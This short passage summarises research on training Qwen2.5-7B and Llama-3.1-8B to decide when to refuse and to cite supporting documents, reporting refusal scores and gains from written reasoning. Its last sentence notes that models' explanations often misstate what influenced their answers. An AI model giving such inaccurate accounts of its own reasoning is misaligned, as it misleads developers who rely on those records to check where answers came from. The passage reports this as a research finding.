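The training most clearly improved the models' decisions about when to refuse to answer. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the precision and recall of refusals, the original models scored at most 0.43 and the trained models at least 0.82. This could prevent some bad citations, because a model that refuses to answer makes no unsupported claims that would need a source.

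With written reasoning, the output of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B was about ten times as long as when the models were trained on the answers alone. With the shortest instructions, the reasoning raised the share of claims that had both support and a suitable citation by about 14 percentage points for Llama and 15 for Qwen. It also gives developers a record of how the model assessed each document. However, models' explanations often misstate what influenced their answers, so the record does not prove that an answer came from the documents it cites.
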